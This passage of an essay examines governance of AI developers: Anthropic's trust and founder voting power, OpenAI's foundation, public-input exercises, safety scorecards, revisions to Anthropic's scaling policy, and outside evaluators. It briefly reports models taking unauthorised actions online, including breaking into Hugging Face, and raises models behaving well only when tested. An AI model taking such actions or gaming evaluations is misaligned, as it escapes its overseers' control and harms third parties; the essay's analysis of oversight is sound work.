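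Ben Bernanke, one of the newer trustees, previously chaired the United States Federal Reserve. Central bankers are not elected either, and many people think it better that they aren't, but elected politicians authorised Bernanke's role there. A president nominated him, the Senate confirmed him, and he had to answer Congress's questions regularly under a law that Congress could change. He may use equally good judgment as a trustee of Anthropic, but the other trustees chose him for that role, without authorisation from elected politicians.

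The trust's power over what Anthropic does is also indirect. In 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. The prospectus for the 2026 listing did not change this, according to NDTV Profit. To stop the release of a model they believed was dangerous, the trustees would have to find out in time and persuade the directors to intervene. If the directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them, and the new directors would have to overrule Amodei. That could work in a slow disagreement about the company's direction, but it is a poor way to stop an imminent release.

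The trustees' information is limited too. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of the charter as it stood before the listing, found that the company had to give the trust five days to intervene before a transfer of stock with at least half of the votes. The release of a new model may well matter more to the public than such a change of control. Directors have a legal right to inspect a Delaware company's records, so the trust relies heavily for information on the directors it elects. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz judged that the trust still looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

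The seven founders have more power than the trust on most other matters. Founder LLC holds a single share for them, which carries 50.1% of the general vote on the remaining directors and shareholders' proposals. The founders decide by majority how to use that vote, so four of them are enough to control the outcome, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells. Under the September plan, the arrangement would last as long as three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

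Mowshowitz also found that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock for special votes, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the new structure was in place, that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. Anthropic thus appears to have moved the power to override its trustees from investors to its own leaders and staff. This protects the trust from shareholders who want higher profits, but it does not help if the founders are wrong about a risk, because the trust would then be trying to restrain people who can overrule it.

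Friedman's exception for the sole proprietor does not cover Anthropic's founders, who are mostly spending other people's money. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder owned about 3.2% of the ordinary Class A stock after the offering, or about 22% as a group. If they also vote those shares together, they have about 61% of the general vote. When they give up profit for safety, other owners bear more than three quarters of the cost.

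Public shareholders paid $81.3 billion in November for roughly 5% of Anthropic, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic told them in the prospectus that they could not change the outcome of a vote or the election of a director "regardless of how they vote". Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from some of the usual rules. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors. Founders with extra votes are common in technology, and The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap. Anthropic is unusual mainly because its founders justify their votes by the public's interests, calling themselves "distinctly equipped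 to be stewards of our mission".

The listing gave outsiders much better information. Gan could estimate how Anthropic divides its compute only because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares. Anyone can read those accounts, including people who own no stock. They do not list the cost of safety work separately, so critics still have to estimate it from other sources. Even so, a member of the public probably gained more from the disclosure than she would from a vote worth a billionth of the company.

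### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's history shows that formal power may have little practical effect. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, whose board kept control when the company started taking investors' money. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors, and staff who held valuable equity. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not run OpenAI without the people who wanted him back.

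Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told anxious clients that weekend that the same thing could not happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. If Israel was right, it was largely because the trust itself cannot dismiss the chief executive, Amodei. That limit reassured clients, but it also makes the trust less of a check on him. If the trust's directors did dismiss him, they would face a staff who, like OpenAI's, held valuable equity.

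In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares and the sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can also stop the company from releasing a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee could use this power the week before a release, and it is much more direct than any power Anthropic's trust has.

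The foundation and the company began with almost the same directors, including Altman. A director who had voted for a release on the company's board could hardly judge it independently for the foundation. The main exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. He stayed off the company's board but may attend its meetings as an observer. The terms of the restructuring called for adding a second foundation-only director within a year. The foundation also resembles Anthropic's trust in choosing its own future directors.

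Unlike the trust, however, the foundation is supervised by public officials, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states. OpenAI agreed to several of these terms to win their acceptance of the restructuring. It must also notify Delaware's attorney general of major changes to its governance. Voters elect both officials, which makes them the only people in either company's structure with a democratic mandate. But only about one American in eight lives in the two states, and nobody outside the United States has a vote. The officials can also enforce only the foundation's broad purpose of benefiting humanity, which rules out very little.

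A paper by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, described in Fortune, compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission, and the board and Unilever later fought in court over what that meant. According to Fortune, these three are the only for-profit companies ever to have an internal guardian with power to override investors. Fried argues that OpenAI's restructuring did not solve the underlying problem. OpenAI's directors in 2023 and the Ben & Jerry's board both ran into trouble when they used their powers against people with more money at stake. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced a public test of that kind, and three cases are too few to show that such guardians always fail.

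### Asking the public

Developers have also asked ordinary people what rules their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to recruit about 1,000 Americans who roughly matched the adult population in age, sex, income and region. The participants proposed 1,127 short rules, for example that an AI should be impartial, and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. Anthropic combined the popular rules into a "constitution", a list of principles it then used to train a small version of Claude.

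About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well in language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and it showed less bias on all nine social characteristics tested. Few customers ever used the publicly trained model, but in 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its commercial model Claude 3.

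OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests, and compared their choices with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The participants' choices agreed with the Model Spec about 80% of the time. OpenAI studied the disagreements, changed some of the wording, and put off or rejected other changes.

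These exercises had modest effects and were probably more representative of the public than a meeting of executives. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. *Participation versus Consent* (Hielscher, Beckmann and Pies, 2015) distinguishes two meanings of democracy in business: taking part in decisions and agreeing to be bound by them. A thousand Americans took part in writing Anthropic's experimental constitution, but this doesn't mean that they, let alone everyone else, agreed to let the company decide.

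Most people in the AI exercises gave quick opinions on short statements or sample answers, without hearing from experts or from anyone a rule would disadvantage. A jury is also a small group of strangers, but people accept its verdicts partly because the law makes them binding and the jurors hear both sides first.

The exercises were also about how a model should talk. The public was not asked in any of them how long to delay a release, how much compute to give to safety or how large a risk of catastrophe to accept. Anthropic has more recently invited people to send in their hardest questions about AI and promised to show how it is addressing them, which could at least lead it to explain its reasons on these subjects. It could go further at little cost. For example, it could show 200 randomly chosen people its testers' estimates for a finished model and let them question a patient who needs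 the model and a biologist worried about its dangers. It could also promise to publish a reply to the group's recommendations before setting the release date.

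## Do safety commitments hold when they become costly?

A promise to consult the public before a release, or to test a model for six more months, is worth little if the company drops it when keeping it becomes expensive. Two scorecards compare what many companies have disclosed with what they promised or ought to do. Better evidence comes from a few decisions in 2026, when developers either gave something up for safety or withdrew a promise to do so.

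### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. These commitments are separate from the White House Accord of 2026. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024.

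The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the commitment on research into risks to society became four indicators, including whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety team. Two researchers separately scored every company, using only documents the companies had published. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

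The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months earlier. The scores need careful reading, as the results for four of the commitments show.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% | Companies that make no such content passed automatically; the eight that do make it averaged 84% |
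| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 passed one of the four indicators by joining a government consortium |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero, although a reward attracts few people if nobody hears of it |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, and some may have kept their defences secret |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. A company that described its defences in detail might help the thief. But at least one company passed each indicator on weight security, so Wang and colleagues think the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

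The scores suggest, but only weakly, that companies keep the promises that cost them least. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising, but only Google and Inflection had shown that their trust and safety teams had real authority. The evidence is weak because nobody measured what each promise cost.

The larger problem is that a company could score zero either because it did nothing or because it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. Some scores may also be too high. Meta passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. A company that was already paying outsiders to find flaws before 2023 would have passed the indicator for doing so without changing anything.

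### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly nine companies behave, regardless of what they have promised. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts used this evidence, which covered 37 indicators, to grade the companies from A to F in areas such as current harms, governance and existential safety. Not every expert graded every area, and the institute averaged the grades they gave.

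Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind came next, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The most relevant finding here is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. OpenAI's framework, for instance, now lets the company adjust its requirements based on what competitors do. Readers can check this by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks, so it depends much less on the experts' judgement than the grades do.

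The grades are easier to dispute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that the heads of the leading developers signed. The experts chose their own weights within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

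Some of the indicators are also odd measures of safety. A company's marks depend partly on whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably decline to do either.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because it gives no credit for safeguards that customers add themselves. This objection is fair for responsible customers, but irresponsible ones can remove safeguards just as easily, and the company can't recall a model once someone has downloaded it.

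### How Anthropic changed its promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable.

The commitment required stronger safeguards when a model crossed a capability threshold. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If these were not ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Without such measures, it would withdraw the model from customers or, where the weakness was in security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at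 least as capable until the security was in place.

Anthropic replaced this arrangement on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Old terms (May 2025) | New terms (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Keep existing safeguards, publish reports on risk every three to six months, and set public safety goals |
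| Stronger safeguards for future models | Required of Anthropic | Mostly recommended to the industry as a whole |
| When Anthropic promises to delay | When the required safeguards are not ready | When it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all rivals near that level can make a strong case that theirs are safe |
| If a rival is careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press the government to act | No promise to delay; if Anthropic relies heavily on the comparison with rivals, its board and trust must approve the risk report |

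"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

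Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had expected the thresholds to show everyone when a model became dangerous, but its testers often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had also moved slowly. One company might be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place, such as protecting weights from the most capable state hackers, so a promise to wait for them could have meant stopping indefinitely.

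The argument about careless rivals is strong if they would continue at the same speed, but weaker if they would slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that rivals will slow down when a company convincingly commits itself to a safer course. A pause might also persuade governments that the danger was real, as Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. They doubt that it would have the same effect if Anthropic reported that the risk was unacceptable but released the model anyway.

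Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused for long, and preferred an honest statement to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also noted that the old terms gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could force it to stop. These are good arguments for the new policy, but they imply that the old promise was worth less than most people believed.

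According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. A promise to pause is useful for a similar reason, because the company makes it before it knows how tempting it will be to continue. Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen when it released itself from the promise.

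### Breach, revision and conditional promises

A company breaches a safety commitment when it acts against a promise that is still in force. Critics often say a company "broke" a commitment when it instead revised the promise and then acted within the new terms, or when it used an exit built into a conditional promise. Using such an exit does not break the promise. Anthropic's policy has provided examples of all three.

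| Anthropic's promise | What happened | How to classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Test models every three months | In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, disclosed this, and lengthened the interval to six months | A minor breach, followed by a revision |
| Define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, before any model reached ASL-3 | It changed the system in October 2024 and released its first model under ASL-3 in May 2025, with ASL-4 only partly defined | A revision |
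| Protect the weights of ASL-3 models from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | In May 2025 it exempted other sophisticated insiders too | A revision |
| Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready | It replaced the promise in February 2026 | A revision of a conditional promise |

Anthropic (2026) deserves credit for recording the late tests in its log of changes and shortfalls. The delays did little harm, and the longer interval was meant to prevent rushed work. A company that could never revise its policy would have to follow rules written for much weaker models.

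Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* revealed the ASL-4 case. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that Anthropic has a defined process for changing it. That answers the accusation that Anthropic broke its commitment, but anyone who had relied on the original promise would have had to find the change in a marked-up document linked from the company's website.

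The timing of the exemption for insiders makes it more troubling. Anthropic called the exemption minor, but narrowed the standard in the same month the company first had to meet it. Perhaps the engineers had only then learned what was practical, but an outsider can't tell whether that was the reason or whether Anthropic weakened the standard to make it easier to meet.

If someone promises to drive a friend to the airport, usually only the friend can release him from the promise. A promise to the public has no single recipient who can do this. Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety policy after consulting the company's trust, so the company in effect releases itself. The old terms required Anthropic to publish a new version before the changes took effect, but now it may publish on the same day.

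Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely consider February's change a broken promise. Williams and Freund answer that the promise had always been conditional. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without similar ones. The first version of the policy limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic widened it in the second.

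Both sides are partly right. "Revision" is accurate because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February rather than using the exit, and there is no sign that it had trained a model in violation of the old terms. But many people had understood the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct them. A company that benefits from seeming to have made an unconditional promise, while keeping an exit in a footnote, can't fairly complain when people feel misled. This may not amount to ethics washing, since the old policy led Anthropic to build real safeguards, including the filters against biological weapons.

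Companies may break safety commitments less often than they revise them, or breaches may only be harder to detect. Leike's complaint that OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get compute suggests that the company may have broken its 2023 compute pledge, but outsiders can't confirm this because they don't know how much compute the team received.

### Pauses after incidents

Developers did stop some of their work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks in August after its models broke into Hugging Face. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from that November, describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

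Anthropic also paused some training after incidents involving its models. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, and the company disclosed others in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, stopped training them in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. Most of the training had resumed by early September with new monitoring.

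These pauses did set the companies back, and companies focused only on speed might have patched the problem and carried on. But an incident also gives a company self-interested reasons to pause. A chemical firm that closes a plant after a leak protects its neighbours, but it also protects itself from another leak, a lawsuit and an angry regulator. OpenAI's models had attacked another company, so OpenAI had strong reasons to stop whether or not it cared about its commitments.

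Pauses of this kind also happen only after something goes wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but said that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Rivals can't plan around a pause they learn about only when it is over, which matters if Fudenberg and Koh are right that developers race less when each can see the others stop.

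### The November delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

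Moving a hundred people, about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, would nearly double the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted in March, a figure Anthropic disputes. Earlier in the year, the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios notes that those teams could return to their old jobs once they met set security criteria.

It is hard to measure how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would lose half of it. But the chips that would have trained the new model could serve customers in the meantime, and Anthropic has more demand than it can meet, so the delay might have raised its revenue in the short run.

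In February Anthropic had argued that pausing alone lets careless developers set the pace, yet nine months later it delayed alone. The two positions are compatible if a short delay reduces its influence only slightly and an indefinite one reduces it a great deal. The company had given up its duty to stop, but a line added to its policy in April made clear that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and it later used that option.

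Amodei also announced an experiment that shows roughly how much Anthropic will do voluntarily. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. It would be easy to conclude that investors reward caution, but other things were also moving the price. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report, lists several:

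- MSCI, which compiles share indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.
- Investors were speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* cites an analyst's estimate that annualised revenue would approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October.
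- Reports were circulating that Anthropic would soon make an announcement about encryption.

The timing is also evidence against attributing the rise in Anthropic's shares simply to the delay. Financial Times' *Anthropic delays next model launch to improve safety* (2026) appeared before trading began in New York, and the shares opened only about 5% higher. They were up 7.8% at around 11 a.m., according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026). About half of the day's gain came after investors had had hours to absorb the news. The shares were already volatile, having climbed 24% from their low the previous Wednesday to Friday's close, before the delay was announced.

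*Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German report, concludes that outsiders cannot tell what caused the rise. The shares may have risen despite the delay. If the index funds and the revenue estimate alone would have lifted them by 20%, the delay cost shareholders about four percentage points. But the price makes it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a disaster.

### When a cost makes a promise credible

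People may believe a company's safety promise because the company has given something up to keep it, which can show what the company cares about, or because breaking the promise would leave the company worse off than keeping it.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that an employer can learn about a job applicant's ability from a degree only if less able people find it much harder to earn one. By the same reasoning, a company's delay is good evidence of its concern for safety only if a less concerned company would have refused to delay.

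The November delay passes this test better than the summer's pauses, because no incident forced it. But it also benefited Anthropic, coming eleven days after the company's shares began trading, and in the same essay Amodei asked Congress for laws that would slow rivals as well. A company that cared only about its reputation might have accepted a six-week delay in return for these benefits. If the delay raised the share price, it would be weaker evidence of sacrifice, because a company that investors reward for being careful can be careful without any particular concern for the public.

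The second way works through penalties. Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company K, and that the company gains V from the precaution itself, perhaps because it avoids an accident. If it breaks the promise secretly, it has a chance q of being caught and then loses R in customers, staff and trust. If it revises the promise openly, it loses a smaller amount, r. A company that considers only its own interests keeps the promise when

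K − V < qR and K − V < r.

For example, suppose a delay costs a company $2 billion but saves it $0.5 billion by preventing accidents, so keeping its promise costs $1.5 billion overall. If the company would lose $5 billion when caught cheating and has a 20% chance of being caught, it expects to lose $1 billion by cheating, which is less than the cost of keeping the promise. If outside evaluators raise the chance of being caught to 60%, the expected loss rises to $3 billion, and keeping the promise costs less than cheating. But if openly revising the promise would cost only $1.2 billion, the company will do that instead.

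The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how better monitoring may produce more revisions instead of more delays. For a promise to hold, a company also has to make it hard to revise. It could promise six months' notice before any weakening, require its trust's consent rather than just consulting it as it does now, or write the promise into contracts with customers, who could then sue. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed itself to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. A specific minimum wouldn't prevent a revision, but it would make one embarrassing, because everyone could see that the company had lowered it from, say, 200 people to 100.

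Companies sometimes have good reason to avoid such restrictions. If a required safeguard turned out to be useless, a company that had to give six months' notice before dropping it would waste that time. This is a reason to attach strict conditions to a few important promises and leave the rest flexible.

### What embedded evaluators can check

Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with employee-like access. Anthropic has already let such evaluators in. They could raise the chance of catching a breach more than any scorecard based on public documents could.

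Evaluators could check many of the claims in this dispute. They could use records of chip use to see whether Anthropic started training its next model before January. Internal plans from October would show whether the company had meant to start in November or had relabeled a delay that would have happened anyway. Staff who had moved to safety could describe their current work. Logs could show whether a new model had contributed to capability research during its 14-day wait, though some cases would be hard to judge because code written to make training safer can also make it faster.

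Outsiders can also test a company's reasoning. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether its models could automate research and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low, partly from a survey of its own staff. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that readers of the report alone could not have found. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

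How much an outside review can achieve depends on the rules for access. Under its February policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Reviewers then see almost everything, must have no financial interest in the company, and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. According to Anthropic, its trust has been able to request a review since April and must approve the reviewer. This is better than the company choosing its own reviewer, but the trust is still part of Anthropic's structure.

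The timing of external testing also matters. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A model that staff already use widely can do damage before customers have access to it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Evaluators who are already on site when a model finishes training could start testing before staff give it access to their work.

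Even complete access would not let evaluators certify that a model is safe, because the company's own scientists often don't know. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials end. An evaluator can confirm that Anthropic ran the trial honestly and still not know how dangerous the model is. A model that recognises a test and behaves well during it could also mislead both evaluators and staff.

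Evaluators at one company also can't see what its rivals are doing, although several of Anthropic's promises now depend on that. To judge whether Anthropic has a clear lead and must therefore delay, its evaluators would need to know how close OpenAI and Google are. Evaluators at these companies could perhaps share their findings, if their confidentiality agreements allowed it.

In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training. Evaluators could report whether it met the targets it set itself in November or lowered them to avoid a longer wait. They could also say that they would have waited until March. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company could still start training the next day.

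## How does the framing change regulation?

A law could stop a company from training a model that evaluators think is unsafe. Whether a country needs such a law depends partly on how people see safety spending. If that spending serves an interest everyone shares, AI companies already have good reason to avoid disasters, and pledges and internal controls may be enough. The Trump administration took roughly this position in 2026. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, says the industry bears much of the responsibility for releasing safe products and points to existing product liability law as a check.

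Someone who sees safety spending as a contested choice will usually want more than this. If a six-month delay protects bystanders but deprives patients of a treatment, the company's good intentions don't determine whose interests should come first. Developers would have to disclose how they divide their compute and staff, and someone outside the company would make the decisions that burden outsiders most. The people affected would also be able to comment before a decision, as they already can when American agencies write binding rules. Those agencies usually have to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and a court can strike down the rule if they don't.

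### Why a shared good may still need a law

Public-benefit framing can also justify strict laws, because companies may want the same thing and still fail to pay for it. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each take a precaution that costs $3 billion. An accident at either company would expose both to lawsuits and a backlash from legislators, so each precaution saves each company $2 billion. The table shows what A and B gain or lose compared with neither acting.

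| | B takes the precaution | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the precaution | A gains $1 billion, B gains $1 billion | A loses $1 billion, B gains $2 billion |
| A skips it | A gains $2 billion, B loses $1 billion | Neither gains or loses |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A is $1 billion better off skipping the precaution whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both skip it, although each would be $1 billion richer if both took it. A law that fined a company more than $1 billion for skipping the precaution would solve the problem, and both companies should welcome it. If the government caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion.

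The financial incentive to skip a precaution is probably much larger than $1 billion. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion scaling AI over five years. Developers will have to outpace their rivals to earn a return on that money, and keep customers from switching to cheaper models that anyone can download.

The table covers only the two companies. Suppose the two precautions together cost users $6 billion in delayed benefits and save bystanders $10 billion. Requiring both would then be worth $6 billion overall, but users would still lose. People who agree on having a law could reasonably disagree about how strict to make it and whether to compensate users.

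### Do voluntary programmes weaken support for laws?

A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to volunteer something milder. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this works. They measured people's support for strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, before and after asking them to imagine that companies had volunteered a weaker alternative. They varied whether all the companies in the industry took part or only half, and whether the alternative was demanding, such as packaging with 70% recycled content, or modest, such as 30%.

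Malhotra and colleagues surveyed American officials, people who had signed a climate petition, and supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. The table shows the approximate fall in support for the strict rule, in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Who answered | All companies, demanding measure | All companies, modest measure | Half the companies, demanding measure | Half the companies, modest measure |
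|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,374 Audubon supporters | 20 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,722 petition signers | 18 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 923 officials | 12 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A sample of 1,708 ordinary Americans also became less supportive, and did not distinguish between demanding and modest measures. In a second survey, of 608 officials, support fell by about 3 points when half the companies took part, 8 points when 95% did and 13 points when all did. The last 5% of companies therefore reduced support by about as much as the 45% before them.

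In some of the simulations in Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when the whole industry took modest steps, and 4% when it took demanding ones. An industry could thus get about four fifths of the political benefit of a demanding commitment from a modest one, provided every company made it.

Later experiments cast doubt on the result for the general public. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, showed more than 2,800 Americans descriptions of companies' actual efforts. Reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for laws requiring deposits on bottles. Reading about Walmart's efforts to protect bees from certain insecticides raised support for regulating those insecticides by about 3 points out of 100. People who read about Walmart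 thought it less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support for them, but they also thought companies were already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support.

Malhotra and colleagues found large effects only when a whole industry took part, and Coca-Cola and Walmart are single companies. But Kim and colleagues also repeated the whole-industry experiment. They found no effect in the full sample, and a fall of less than two points among participants who had passed a check on whether they took in the information. Voluntary programmes probably do little to change ordinary voters' minds.

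The finding about officials is harder to dismiss, because Kim and colleagues surveyed only the public. But only about 9% of the officials whom Malhotra and colleagues invited to the first survey completed it, and three quarters of those worked in local government. Still, officials, unlike voters, may need a reason to put off a difficult vote, and they can point to a voluntary programme.

AI companies have made safety pledges since 2023, but most Americans still want laws. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), likely voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% of adults would let the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in the seven countries they surveyed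 preferred government authority to private authority on average, although Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. None of these surveys measured how many people would have wanted laws if the companies had promised nothing.

Pledges could also reduce support for regulation more slowly, by making people trust the companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies supported regulation less, mainly because they saw less risk. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, so the effect may be small or depend on the country.

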